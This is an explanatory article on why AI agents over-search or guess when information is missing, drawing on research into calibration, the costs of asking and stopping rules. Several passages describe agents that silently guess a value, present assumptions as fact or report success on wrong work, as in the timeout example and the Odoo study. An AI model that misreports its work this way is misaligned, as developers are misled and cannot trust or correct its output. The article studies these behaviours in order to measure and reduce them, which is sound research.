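# When AI agents search instead of asking: overconfidence, wasted work and how to measure it

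## What happens when an agent searches for something it cannot find

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file search or a command line. When an agent lacks information that its task needs, it can search for it, guess it, or ask a person who knows. Some agents keep searching long past the point where asking would have taken less work. One possible explanation is overconfidence, meaning that the agent overestimates how often it will find the information or manage without it. Published work shows that agents overestimate their chances of success and rarely ask at the right time. It is much less settled whether the overestimate causes the failure to ask.

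In a constructed example, a developer tells a coding agent to set the timeout of a payment client (how long the program waits for the payment provider before giving up) to "the value operations agreed on". The operations team agreed on 12 seconds in a call, but nobody wrote it down. The repository, which holds the project's code and its history, contains four other timeouts that look plausible: 5 seconds in a test file, 30 in the configuration of the trial environment, 45 in an old deployment script and 60 as a library's default.

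Suppose the agent searches for the word "timeout", opens the configuration, reads the latest changes to it and looks through a folder of operations notes. After these four steps it has found four candidate values but no record of an agreement, so it asks the developer which value operations chose. The developer answers in one line, and the agent writes 12.

The agent might instead guess immediately. Thirty seconds is a common timeout for a payment client, so the agent writes 30 and reports success. No test checks the number, so none fails. The developer may find out weeks later, when customers complain about hanging payments.

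The agent may instead keep searching. It reads the configuration of neighbouring services, two years of change messages, closed tickets and the payment provider's documentation. After eighty steps it has found nothing new, and it writes 30. This answer is just as wrong as the instant guess, and the developer has waited much longer for it. It may also look better supported, because the agent can now cite a configuration file and a change from last spring.

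### What a step costs

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and model work together. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, such as a search for "timeout" across all files. The harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of another tool call. That message can be a question, so the model can ask without a special tool, though Claude Code has one, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

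Whether an agent asks for clarification seems to depend a good deal on the harness. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, blurring or removing information in six ways. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so a model's result in one harness may not carry over to another.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Providers commonly charge by the token, and the history goes back to the model at every step, so long searches cost more than their length suggests. In a made-up example, the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 with each step. Over four searches and a question to the user, the model receives 65,000 tokens. Over eighty searches and a final answer, it receives about 5.7 million, which is 87 times as many tokens for twenty times as many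 searches. The real bill grows more slowly because providers can reuse the computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed. Bolin explains that this reuse makes the model's work grow roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation, instead of with its square.

Each step also takes time, since the agent has to wait for the model and then for the tool. It also uses up part of the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including the ones it writes. At the figures above, the eighty-step search would end with a prompt of 130,000 tokens. When the window gets too full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then be lost, so an agent that searches for long enough can lose part of what the developer told it at the start.

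Asking questions also has drawbacks, and *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the person has to interrupt other work, the task stops until the answer comes, and too many questions reduce the person's trust in the agent. How long an agent should search before asking depends on how serious these drawbacks are and how likely the next step is to find something.

### What is missing, and whether a search could find it

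The developer's request is an underspecified task, meaning that its instructions are incomplete, unclear or contradictory about something the agent needs to know to do it correctly. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call a task underspecified if the missing information would stop even an expert from solving it. Pu and colleagues use the term only for requests that lack something critical, and call requests with several valid readings ambiguous instead. A broader definition that covers both is more useful for testing agents, because in either case the agent must choose whether to search, guess or ask.

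A blocker is a gap that the agent must resolve before it can do the task correctly. The term comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), who planted 1,131 blockers in 300 programming and database tasks. In 42% of the blockers a required value is missing, in 36% the request can be read in several ways, and in 22% the instructions contradict each other. One of the contradictory questions asks about schools in northern California and then names southern ones.

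The timeout request falls between missing and blurred, because it omits the number but includes a phrase that refers to it. Vague wording like this may mislead agents more than leaving the information out entirely. Pu and colleagues either deleted parts of a request or replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". They report that the vague phrases often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, and suggest that deletion may make the gap easier to notice. They compared these ways of removing information on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the result may not hold for other models.

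An agent that hits a blocker may still find what it needs by searching. *Asking What Matters* (2026) defines an information need as something that is missing from the description of a software problem and that an agent needs to fix the problem correctly without making assumptions it cannot verify. Many things missing from a description are in the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish the location of the files to change, which an agent can work out from the code, from details such as the program's expected behaviour. An agent that asks for a file path uses a question on something it could have looked up.

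Unobtainable information is the narrower case in which the task needs information that no search open to the agent would reveal but a person could supply. Trinh and colleagues wrote their blockers to meet this standard, and also required that the answer be practically impossible to guess. A precise timeout in milliseconds is one of their examples. They exclude common defaults such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess them.

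What an agent can find depends partly on its tools. *BeyondSWE* (2026) documents an agent that had to support a change in another organisation's server software, but whose repository did not contain the server's code. The agent recognised this and searched the web for the source file by name. Web search tends to favour user documentation, though, which does not contain the exact logic the agent needed. With direct access to the server's repository, the agent might have found it in a single step.

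Wasted work means the search steps beyond those that an agent with accurate beliefs about what it can find would have taken. A search can be worthwhile even if it fails. The agent that asked after four steps also failed to find the agreed value, but a folder of operations notes was a sensible place to look because teams do write such decisions down. Early steps also show the agent that it is missing information. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no way to inspect the database, the share of blockers that its questions resolved fell from 61% to 11%. So an agent that asks before it has looked at anything will miss most of what it needs to ask about. In the eighty-step search, the waste begins only after the agent has checked the likely places, perhaps at step six or step fifteen, and counting the wasted steps requires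 some standard for what a well-informed agent would have done.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration and overconfidence describe how well someone's stated probabilities match what happens. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a chance of rain every morning for a year. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and her other forecasts match the outcomes in the same way. If her forecasts average 70% over the year but it rains on 40% of the days, she is overconfident about rain.

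Discrimination is a forecaster's ability to give higher probabilities of rain to days that turn out wet than to days that stay dry. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who announces 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A colleague who announces 95% before every wet day and 75% before every dry one is badly overconfident, but people can still plan around her forecasts once they learn that 75% means "dry". Similarly, if an agent's confidence is too high but still higher when it succeeds than when it fails, a developer can correct for it, for instance by having the agent ask whenever its confidence drops below 90%. If its confidence is high regardless of the outcome, the developer can't use it to decide when the agent should ask.

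*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had solved a coding task. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished solutions, its estimates averaged 77%, while the true success rate was 22%. Its estimates were also barely better than chance at separating good solutions from bad ones.

These figures are success estimates, the stated probabilities that the task will come out correctly. The timeout example also involves an availability estimate, the stated probability that searching can find the missing information. The two estimates can differ. An agent might put 90% on finishing the job, because it thinks any reasonable timeout will do, but only 10% on finding the value that operations chose. It then has good reason to guess, whereas it would have reason to keep reading if it put 90%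 on finding the value. Kaddour and colleagues measured success estimates on standard benchmark tasks from which they had not removed any information, so we can't tell from their result whether agents also overestimate their chances of finding missing information.

### Long searches and silent guesses

Overconfidence could thus lead an agent to read eighty files in search of something it cannot find, or to read none and guess without saying so. A developer who looks for problems by sorting runs by cost will notice the long search but miss the guess, because that run is short and cheap and ends in a report of success.

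Both patterns appear in the tests by Trinh and colleagues. The GPT models of early 2026 acted fast on wrong beliefs and used the fewest tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept exploring and used up to five times as many tokens as other models. A language model that classified the failures on database tasks identified 40 Claude runs with tool-use failures. In 33 of them, the agent never made the decisive call, typically because it kept inspecting the database until it ran out of steps. The agent had nobody to ask in those runs, but when the researchers added a way to ask, the proportion fell only a little, to 21 of 30. Claude asked 4.5 questions per database task, compared with 1.0 and 1.7 for the two GPT models, so an agent that searches for a long time can still ask questions. The difference between the two makers' models may not last, since GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the blockers on the same benchmark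 by asking, up from 25% for GPT-5.4.

Claude's long runs are not clear evidence of overconfidence about finding the answer, because Trinh and colleagues did not ask the agents for probabilities and part of their evidence points the other way. Among 20 Claude runs in which the agent had nobody to ask and either pursued the wrong aim or made something up, the agent recognised in 9 that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. By the end of those 9 runs, something other than a belief that the answer was about to turn up was keeping the agent going.

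The number of steps an agent takes also does not show what it was doing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues hid details from tasks given to two 2025 models. Both averaged about 65 steps, although Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code extensively and tried several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder filled the gaps from its own knowledge. When the researchers then required the agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks but its average rose to 75 steps, so asking does not automatically shorten a run. In tests by Huang and colleagues, vague or missing context raised token use more than unclear goals or constraints did, without improving success, so it may be especially likely to lengthen runs.

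The log should also have a separate entry for how each search ended. *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents by how they respond to missing information: they ask and wait, ask while going ahead, go ahead on an assumption and flag it, go ahead and treat the assumption as fact, or leave out the affected part without saying so. In the timeout example, the agent that guessed instantly and the agent that searched for eighty steps both presented an unsupported number as fact. If either had said that it couldn't find the agreed value and had used 30 seconds for now, the developer could have corrected it in a minute.

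## How overconfidence in a task differs from overconfidence in a factual answer

An agent working on the timeout request can misjudge what information the model already has, what a search would find, and whether it will complete the task correctly. Much of the research on language models' confidence concerns factual questions, which involve only the information the model already has. Results from that research may not apply to an agent that has to search and act.

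### Knowing, finding and succeeding

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, define P(IK), short for "probability that I know", as the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. They had a model answer trivia questions 30 times each and trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. Its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on arithmetic, programming and story completion they were often far off, mostly too low.

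P(IK) counts a lucky guess as knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks at random. In the timeout example, a model that guesses 12 seconds one time in twenty has a P(IK) of 5%, although it has no information about the agreement.

Later work finds that chat models are often too confident about their answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence on average, and their confidence fell too little as questions got harder. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Models may be overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large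 Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, report that six models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to agents with P(IS), "probability that I succeed". This is the probability that an agent built on a given model will complete a task, given the information available at that moment. They contrast knowing the capital of France with fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. A success estimate is the value an agent states for P(IS).

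Whether an agent can find missing information is a separate question from whether it already knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues' model gave an 18% probability that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This probability, called P(IK), rose to 78% when the researchers put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. An agent would have to find that article itself, and its availability estimate is about whether that search will succeed.

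The table shows how the three probabilities can differ, using invented figures for five versions of the timeout task.

| Where the right timeout is | Model knows it | Search finds it | Agent completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the default of a popular library | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| In the operations notes | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| In the notes, but the agent must change six services to match | 5% | 95% | 40% |
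| Agreed in a call, and the agent cannot ask | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Agreed in a call, and the agent can ask | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the agent can ask questions, so the agent's estimate of success is hard to interpret unless it knows whether it can ask.

If the agent does not ask, its success estimate should equal a × f + (1 − a) × g, where a is its availability estimate, f is its probability of success if it finds the value, and g is that probability if it has to guess. Suppose one agent thinks any sensible timeout will work (a = 10%, f = 95%, g = 90%), and another is convinced that somebody wrote the value down (a = 95%, f = 95%, g = 5%). Both success estimates come to 90.5%, although the first agent has reason to guess and the second has reason to keep reading. A tester who asks only for the success estimate can't tell the two agents apart.

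### How small errors add up

A task can take dozens of steps, and several of them may have to go right. If a task needs twenty independent steps and each works 95% of the time, the task succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). An agent that believes each step works 98% of the time would expect to succeed about 67% of the time, so overconfidence of 3 percentage points about each step becomes 31 points about the task.

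Real steps are rarely independent. If the only risk is a 5% chance of one misunderstanding that ruins all twenty steps, the task still succeeds 95% of the time. Agents can also repair some of their mistakes, such as after a failed test. The 36% figure therefore shows how an error too small to notice on a single step can matter over a long task, but it doesn't predict how often any real agent will succeed.

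In a search, by contrast, having more places to look can raise the chance of success, because the agent needs to find the value only once. Twenty places that each have a 5% chance of containing it give a 64% chance of success if the chances are independent. They aren't independent in the timeout example, because all twenty searches will fail if nobody wrote the value down. An agent that overlooks this will overestimate its chance of finding the value in the places it hasn't checked yet.

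Models seem to be overconfident even on tasks that have only two parts. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) had 16 models predict their performance on 112 tasks that each combined two fields of knowledge. Every model had an average confidence above 73% but got less than 54% of the tasks right.

### What the agent learns as it works

An agent's actions affect whether its task succeeds, whereas nothing a model does changes the capital of France. Doubt can make success more likely, because an agent that doubts its work may run another test and fix a fault. A confident agent may skip the test. Results also vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. A single run therefore doesn't reveal an agent's chance of success on a particular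 task.

Each step also gives the agent new evidence, which ought to change its estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. Most models' estimates did not improve as the models learned more about the task, contrary to what the researchers expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

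Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks. They asked for confidence only after the agent had finished, so their results don't show whether newer models update their estimates better during a task.

Overconfidence may also depend on the kind of tool a model uses. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answering from memory with versions that used tools. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence on those it got wrong both with and without tools was 88% from memory and 95% after training with a search tool. On competition mathematics, the same measure fell from 97% to 87% after training with a tool that runs code. Xuan and colleagues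 attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. However, the tools were used on different subjects, which may explain part of the difference. In *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), search had a similar effect on a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59% to 65% when it could search the web.

An agent could make the same mistake on the timeout task. Seeing 30 seconds in a configuration file might make it more confident in that value, even though the file contains no evidence of an agreement.

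### Feedback on the code but not on the business

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) studied tasks in which an agent gets clear feedback on only part of its work. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that firms use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to run the company by writing and executing code. The models had a login for the database and short examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual.

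In one task the agent had to supply 40 chairs to one customer within 7 days and 30 to another within 10, while staying within both budgets and keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. A separate program then checked the database to see whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best solution, linked the records correctly and followed company policy.

On ten easy tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. The researchers then tested both models on 20 tasks of increasing difficulty, and performance broke down as the number of constraints grew. In one crude mistake, an agent that was supposed to order only from American suppliers picked those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country. The agents almost always reported success, whether their solutions were right or wrong.

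Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agent receives. Odoo returns an error if the agent's code contains a wrong field name, so the agent can correct it, but Odoo accepts an order from a supplier in the wrong country. They suggest that training makes this worse, because coding models learn from tasks that count code as successful if it runs and passes its tests. The timeout task has the same weakness, since no test checks the number.

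This explanation is plausible, but Ivanov and colleagues did not test it. They didn't ask the agents for probabilities, so the reports of success may reflect a habit of ending on good news more than a belief that the task succeeded. They also didn't vary the feedback. A direct test would have Odoo show warnings about policy violations in half of the runs, then compare how often agents claim success in the runs that still fail.

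In one of their cases, an agent had to write off circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that the boards must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location of that kind and found none. It concluded that somebody had already discarded them, but they were in the warehouse with all the others. An empty result can mean that something doesn't exist or that the agent looked in the wrong place, and a valid query produces no error in either case. The agent gave up too early, so misjudging what a search can find doesn't always lead to a longer search.

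### Asking, abstaining and the cost of work

In a quiz, a model that doesn't know the answer can abstain, which avoids a mistake but leaves the question unanswered. An agent that asks a person can still complete the task, so it needs to be more confident before going ahead alone than a model needs to be before answering a quiz question.

Barkan and colleagues' experiment with contracts helps show the difference. They offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, while declining a job paid nothing. A risk-neutral model should accept a job whenever it estimates its chance of success at above 50%. Suppose it could also ask a question for 10 cents and then be certain to succeed. Asking would earn 90 cents, so the model should work without asking only if it estimates its chance of success at above 95%. A model that estimates 70% should accept the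 job in the original experiment, but should ask if it can.

The models' decisions in this experiment were roughly rational given their own estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high. This is some evidence that overconfidence affects what models do, although none of them had the option to ask. Wang's results are evidence against this. Models often went ahead and failed in fields where they were weak, and giving them their own calibration scores did not significantly reduce these failures. Barkan and colleagues measured self-knowledge by asking for an estimate and a decision on each contract, which may have encouraged models to make the two agree, whereas Wang measured it in a separate experiment.

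Overconfidence in a task can lead to wasted work as well as a wrong answer, but the usual measures of confidence don't count the wasted work. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that states 90% and writes the wrong timeout scores 0.81, whether it took four steps or eighty. If it finds the right value after seventy needless steps, it scores 0.01, close to a perfect 0. Rabanser and colleagues saw Gemini and many Claude models take more actions on hard tasks, but a calibration score can't show whether those extra actions were worthwhile.

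### Whether the same models show both

The best way to compare factual and task overconfidence would be to measure both in the same models. Wang comes closest to this. In that study, 16 models answered questions in eight fields and made predictions about tasks that combined two of those fields. The models were overconfident on both, and their predictions were further off on the combined tasks. But a two-part task is much shorter than a typical agent run, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, the text gives 94% as the highest rate of confident failure, while the results list 100% for DeepSeek-V3.

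Other comparisons are less direct. Barkan and colleagues found that models distinguished programming tasks they could solve from those they couldn't about as well as models in another team's study did with trivia questions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training models to judge their knowledge of trivia also improved their self-assessment on school science questions. The paper warns that results for the two kinds of question are hard to compare, because a test of whether a model can judge its own reasoning may partly measure the reasoning itself. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess and regulate their own thinking, lists as unresolved whether this ability is general or specific to each kind of task.

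None of these studies measures all three kinds of estimate in the same models: confidence in factual answers, chances of success on long tasks, and whether the information sought is available. The contrast between overconfidence about facts and about tasks therefore rests mostly on definitions and separate experiments. Good calibration on trivia is weak evidence that an agent will judge a long task well, and even weaker evidence that it will recognise when a search is hopeless.

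## When an agent should stop searching and ask

An agent should keep searching only while the next step saves more work, on average, than it adds. A simple rule can make this precise, using invented numbers for illustration. It describes what an agent should do given its beliefs, though real agents may decide differently.

### A simple stopping rule

Suppose an agent lacks a piece of information and believes with probability q, its availability estimate, that searching can find it. If it can, each search step has probability h of finding it. Each step carries a penalty c, and asking a person carries a penalty a, which includes the wait and the interruption. (In the earlier formula for the success estimate, a stood for something else.) For now, assume that the person always answers correctly and that the agent recognises the right value when it sees it.

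Each failed step is evidence that the information isn't there. If it can be found, n steps in a row will all fail with probability (1 − h)^n. If it can't, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it can be found after n failed steps are

q/(1 − q) × (1 − h)^n

With q = 0.6 and h = 0.1, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and fall by a tenth with each failure. After four failures they are 0.98 to 1, a probability of just under 50%.

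Call the current probability p. An agent that asks now pays a. If it takes one more step first, it pays c for the step and then pays a only if the step fails. The step succeeds with probability p × h, so it saves p × h × a on average. It is worth taking as long as

p × h × a > c

If a step costs 1 and a question costs 20, the agent should search while p is above 50%. The table shows when agents with different beliefs and costs should ask, with h = 0.1 and c = 1 throughout.

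| Availability estimate (q) | Cost of asking (a) | Ask once p falls to | Failed steps before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 50% | 4 |
| 95% | 20 | 50% | 28 |
| 99% | 20 | 50% | 44 |
| 60% | 200 | 5% | 32 |

The number of steps depends on the odds, so it changes a lot with small differences in q near 100%. Raising q from 95% to 99% adds 16 steps. An agent that starts at 100% never asks, because no number of failures can lower that probability. Under the same assumptions, the eighty-step search for the timeout would be justified only if the agent started out about 99.98% sure that somebody had written the value down.

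The rule compares asking now with taking exactly one more step and ignores longer plans. This is enough here because p falls with every failure, so each further step is worth less than the one before. If the next step isn't worth taking, no later step will be, and a plan of several such steps only adds their losses together. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) proves a similar result for a seller waiting for a better price. Looking one step ahead is optimal there if, once stopping looks best, it still looks best after any further wait.

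The shortcut can fail when an unsuccessful step makes the next one more promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the value is in one of ten equally likely files, and that opening a file takes 1 unit of effort while asking takes 15. Opening the first file has a 6% chance of success, so it saves only 0.9 units on average. Under the one-step rule, the agent would ask. But an agent that reads files until it finds the value, and asks only if none of the ten contains it, uses 13.3 units on average. Each file without the value makes each remaining file more likely to contain it, and from the third file on, every step saves more effort on average than it takes. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) describes such early losses as an investment in reaching a point where searching is worthwhile again. Listing a folder's contents is a similar investment, because it doesn't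 find the value but shows the agent where to look.

When an agent looks in the most likely places first, its chance of success per step falls as it goes, so it should ask sooner than it would under the rule with a constant h.

### Why a long search does not prove overconfidence

Suppose the information can be found 60% of the time and a question counts as 20 search steps. An agent that knows the true chance and asks after 4 failed steps averages 19.5 steps in total, including the question if it needs one. An agent that believes the chance is 95% and searches for up to 28 steps before asking averages 25.5, and one that believes it is 99% averages 31.7. Compared with asking immediately, searching first saves even the accurate agent only half a step, while overconfidence adds at least 5.5.

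But if asking costs 200, the same accurate agent should search for up to 32 steps. Its average cost is then 103, compared with 162 if it asks after 4 failures. Its log would look much like that of the agent that was 95% sure and faced a cost of 20. So a long search alone doesn't prove that an agent is overconfident. The agent may have a good reason to avoid asking, or may have learned to treat questions as more costly than they are. A tester can separate these explanations by varying the cost of asking while keeping the information equally easy to find.

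There is some evidence that agents adjust how often they ask to how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues gave agents simulated users ranging from readily available supervisors to busy executives, and the agents asked more questions when the user had more time.

A lower chance of success per step can also mean that an agent should search for longer. With q = 0.6 and a = 200, an agent that estimates a 2% chance of success per step should search for 75 steps before asking, compared with 32 at 10%. It expects most steps to fail even if the information is there, so it learns little from each failure. If a is only 20, the same agent shouldn't search at all, because a step would take more effort than it would save on average. An agent can therefore correctly estimate the chance that the information exists and still search for too long because it misjudges how quickly it would find it.

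The rule shows how overconfidence could cause long searches, but it doesn't prove that this happens. It would happen only if agents act, at least roughly, on their availability estimates. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues is some evidence that they do, but it involved estimates of success, not availability.

### Reasons to search before asking

People often take much longer to answer a question than an agent takes to open a file. If each step takes fifteen seconds, a five-minute wait for an answer is equivalent to 20 steps, and a fifty-minute wait to 200. A developer who is watching the agent might answer within a minute, but a colleague in operations might be in meetings all morning.

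Interruptions also take up attention. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. This is a correlation, so the interruptions may not have made them less careful. But if tired developers approve things without reading them, frequent questions could also make their answers worse. Still, when asked about autonomy in the same survey, developers mentioned wanting the agent to ask instead of guess.

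Many answers are already in the files or the conversation. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing clarifying questions in programming tasks, notes that agents may ask about things already settled in the requirements or earlier exchanges. A developer who has to repeat something from the project's documentation will probably be less patient with the next question.

An agent can find some gaps only by exploring, which is why Claude resolved far fewer blockers in Trinh and colleagues' study when it could ask but not inspect the database. Exploring can also improve the question. An agent that has read nothing can only ask what the timeout should be. After four steps, it can also list the values it found, and the developer can see that the right one isn't among them. The stopping rule ignores this benefit, so it probably undervalues the first few steps.

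These reasons support a short search, but not working on a guess in the meantime. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They gave agents 84 task versions with missing information, turned off their ability to ask, and supplied the information partway through. They set the timing as a share of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. An agent counted as successful if at least one of three attempts worked.

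The effect of delay depended on what was missing. On short tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they received the information after 10% of the usual actions, 50% after 30%, and 39% after 70%. Without the information, they succeeded 40% of the time. When agents didn't know which data to use, success fell more gradually, from 46% if they were told after 10% of the actions to 36% after 50%, compared with 33% if they were never told. Gulati and colleagues attribute this difference to how much of the work depends on the missing information. If half the actions so far relied on it, an answer can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. A wrong goal affects nearly everything an agent does, whereas a missing data source affects only some steps, and the agent can sometimes identify the right source by exploring.

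These results come from small groups of 18 task and model combinations for unclear goals and 28 for missing data. According to the paper's abstract, agents that get clarification past the midpoint do worse than if they had never asked, but the paper's results on programming tasks contradict this. Agents that received the missing goal after 90% of the usual actions succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never received it. Late answers also helped with the other three kinds of missing information.

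The agents in this experiment were carrying out the task, so a late answer could mean undoing work. An agent that only reads files has nothing to undo, so a late answer wastes only the search. In the timeout example, the agent risks little by reading the operations notes before it asks. Changing six services to a 30-second timeout before asking would be riskier, because the agent might have to change them back.

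### When the person may not answer or may be wrong

An agent should search longer before asking someone who may not reply, because it could interrupt them, wait, and still not know the timeout. Suppose half of all questions go unanswered and the agent repeats its question until somebody replies. It will ask twice on average, which doubles the burden of getting an answer from 20 to 40. With q = 0.6, it should then ask after 15 failed steps instead of 4. If it can keep searching while it waits, it has less reason to put off asking. If nobody will ever reply, it has to choose between searching and guessing.

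A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, because the agent will probably trust it. The developer might remember 30 seconds from an old configuration when operations agreed on 12. An agent should weigh the expected harm from such mistakes when deciding whether to ask, and search longer when the person is unreliable and errors would be very harmful. Files can be wrong too. If the repository is full of outdated values, an agent may do better to ask a developer with an imperfect memory than to trust the first number it finds. It can also reduce the risk by asking where the value comes from, or by asking the person who made the decision.

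### What an answer is worth

The stopping rule assumes that the agent must eventually find the information or ask for it, but often the agent can also guess. Suppose using the wrong timeout would be as bad as losing 100 steps, and asking a question would be as bad as losing 20. If the agent's best guess has a 95% chance of being right, guessing loses 5 steps on average, so it is better than asking. It is also better than searching again, because a step with a 10% chance of success would save at most 0.5 steps on average, which is less than the step it uses. If the best guess has only a 5% chance of being right, guessing loses 95 steps on average, and the agent should ask or search.

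In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning it is expected to improve a decision. In this example, a reliable answer is worth 5 to the agent with the good guess and 95 to the agent with the bad one. Several recent methods have agents estimate this value before asking a question.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the idea to tool calls. When a user says "cancel my subscription", for example, the agent has to decide which service to cancel and from which date. Their SAGE-Agent first lists candidate calls and gives each one a weight, which stands for the chance that it is what the user wants. It then scores each possible question by its expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

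EVPI = expected weight of the best candidate after the answer − weight of the best candidate now

Suppose an agent has four candidates for the timeout (5, 30, 45 and 60 seconds), each with a weight of 25%. Asking which one is right would raise the best candidate's weight to 100%, so the question is worth 75 percentage points. Asking whether the timeout is above 40 seconds would leave two candidates at 50% each, so it is worth 25 points.

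SAGE-Agent lowers a question's score for each earlier question about the same parameter (a value the tool call needs). It stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the leading candidate's weight, when one candidate is certain enough, or when it reaches its question limit. Because the first question about any parameter carries no penalty, the method discourages repetition but doesn't penalize interrupting the user.

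Suri and colleagues tested this on requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. To make some requests ambiguous, they took tool calls that had worked, hid up to three values and had GPT-4o write requests that left those values out. Another language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls completely right, compared with 55.7% for the best competing method and 42.9% for a standard agent that could ask questions. It asked 1.4 questions per task, while the other methods asked between 2.1 and 3.4. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, it beat the best competitor by only 2 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 7–39% is relative to the competitors' scores and matches only the GPT-4o results.

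SAGE-Agent also asked about one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed. The other methods asked more, but ideally an agent would ask none. With the penalty for repeated questions, the number of questions fell by 18–27% and the other results hardly changed, so penalizing the first question too might help.

The weights depend on whether the model has filled in each parameter, not on the model's stated confidence. A filled-in parameter counts as certain, while the certainty of a blank one depends on how many values are possible. Suri and colleagues see this as an advantage because it separates what the user left open from what the model predicts. However, the model's output still determines which parameters are blank. If the model fills in 30 seconds when the developer never asked for it, the method treats that value as certain, so the agent has no reason to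 ask. The calculation also assumes that one of the four candidates is right, but the correct timeout, 12 seconds, isn't among them.

### Stakes and corrections

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that considers both the stakes of the task and a penalty for every question. For each question it could ask, the agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its final decision, averages these improvements according to how likely the answers are, and subtracts the penalty. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts. In one test, the agent had to guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking for longer when diagnosing diseases, as it should when mistakes are more serious.

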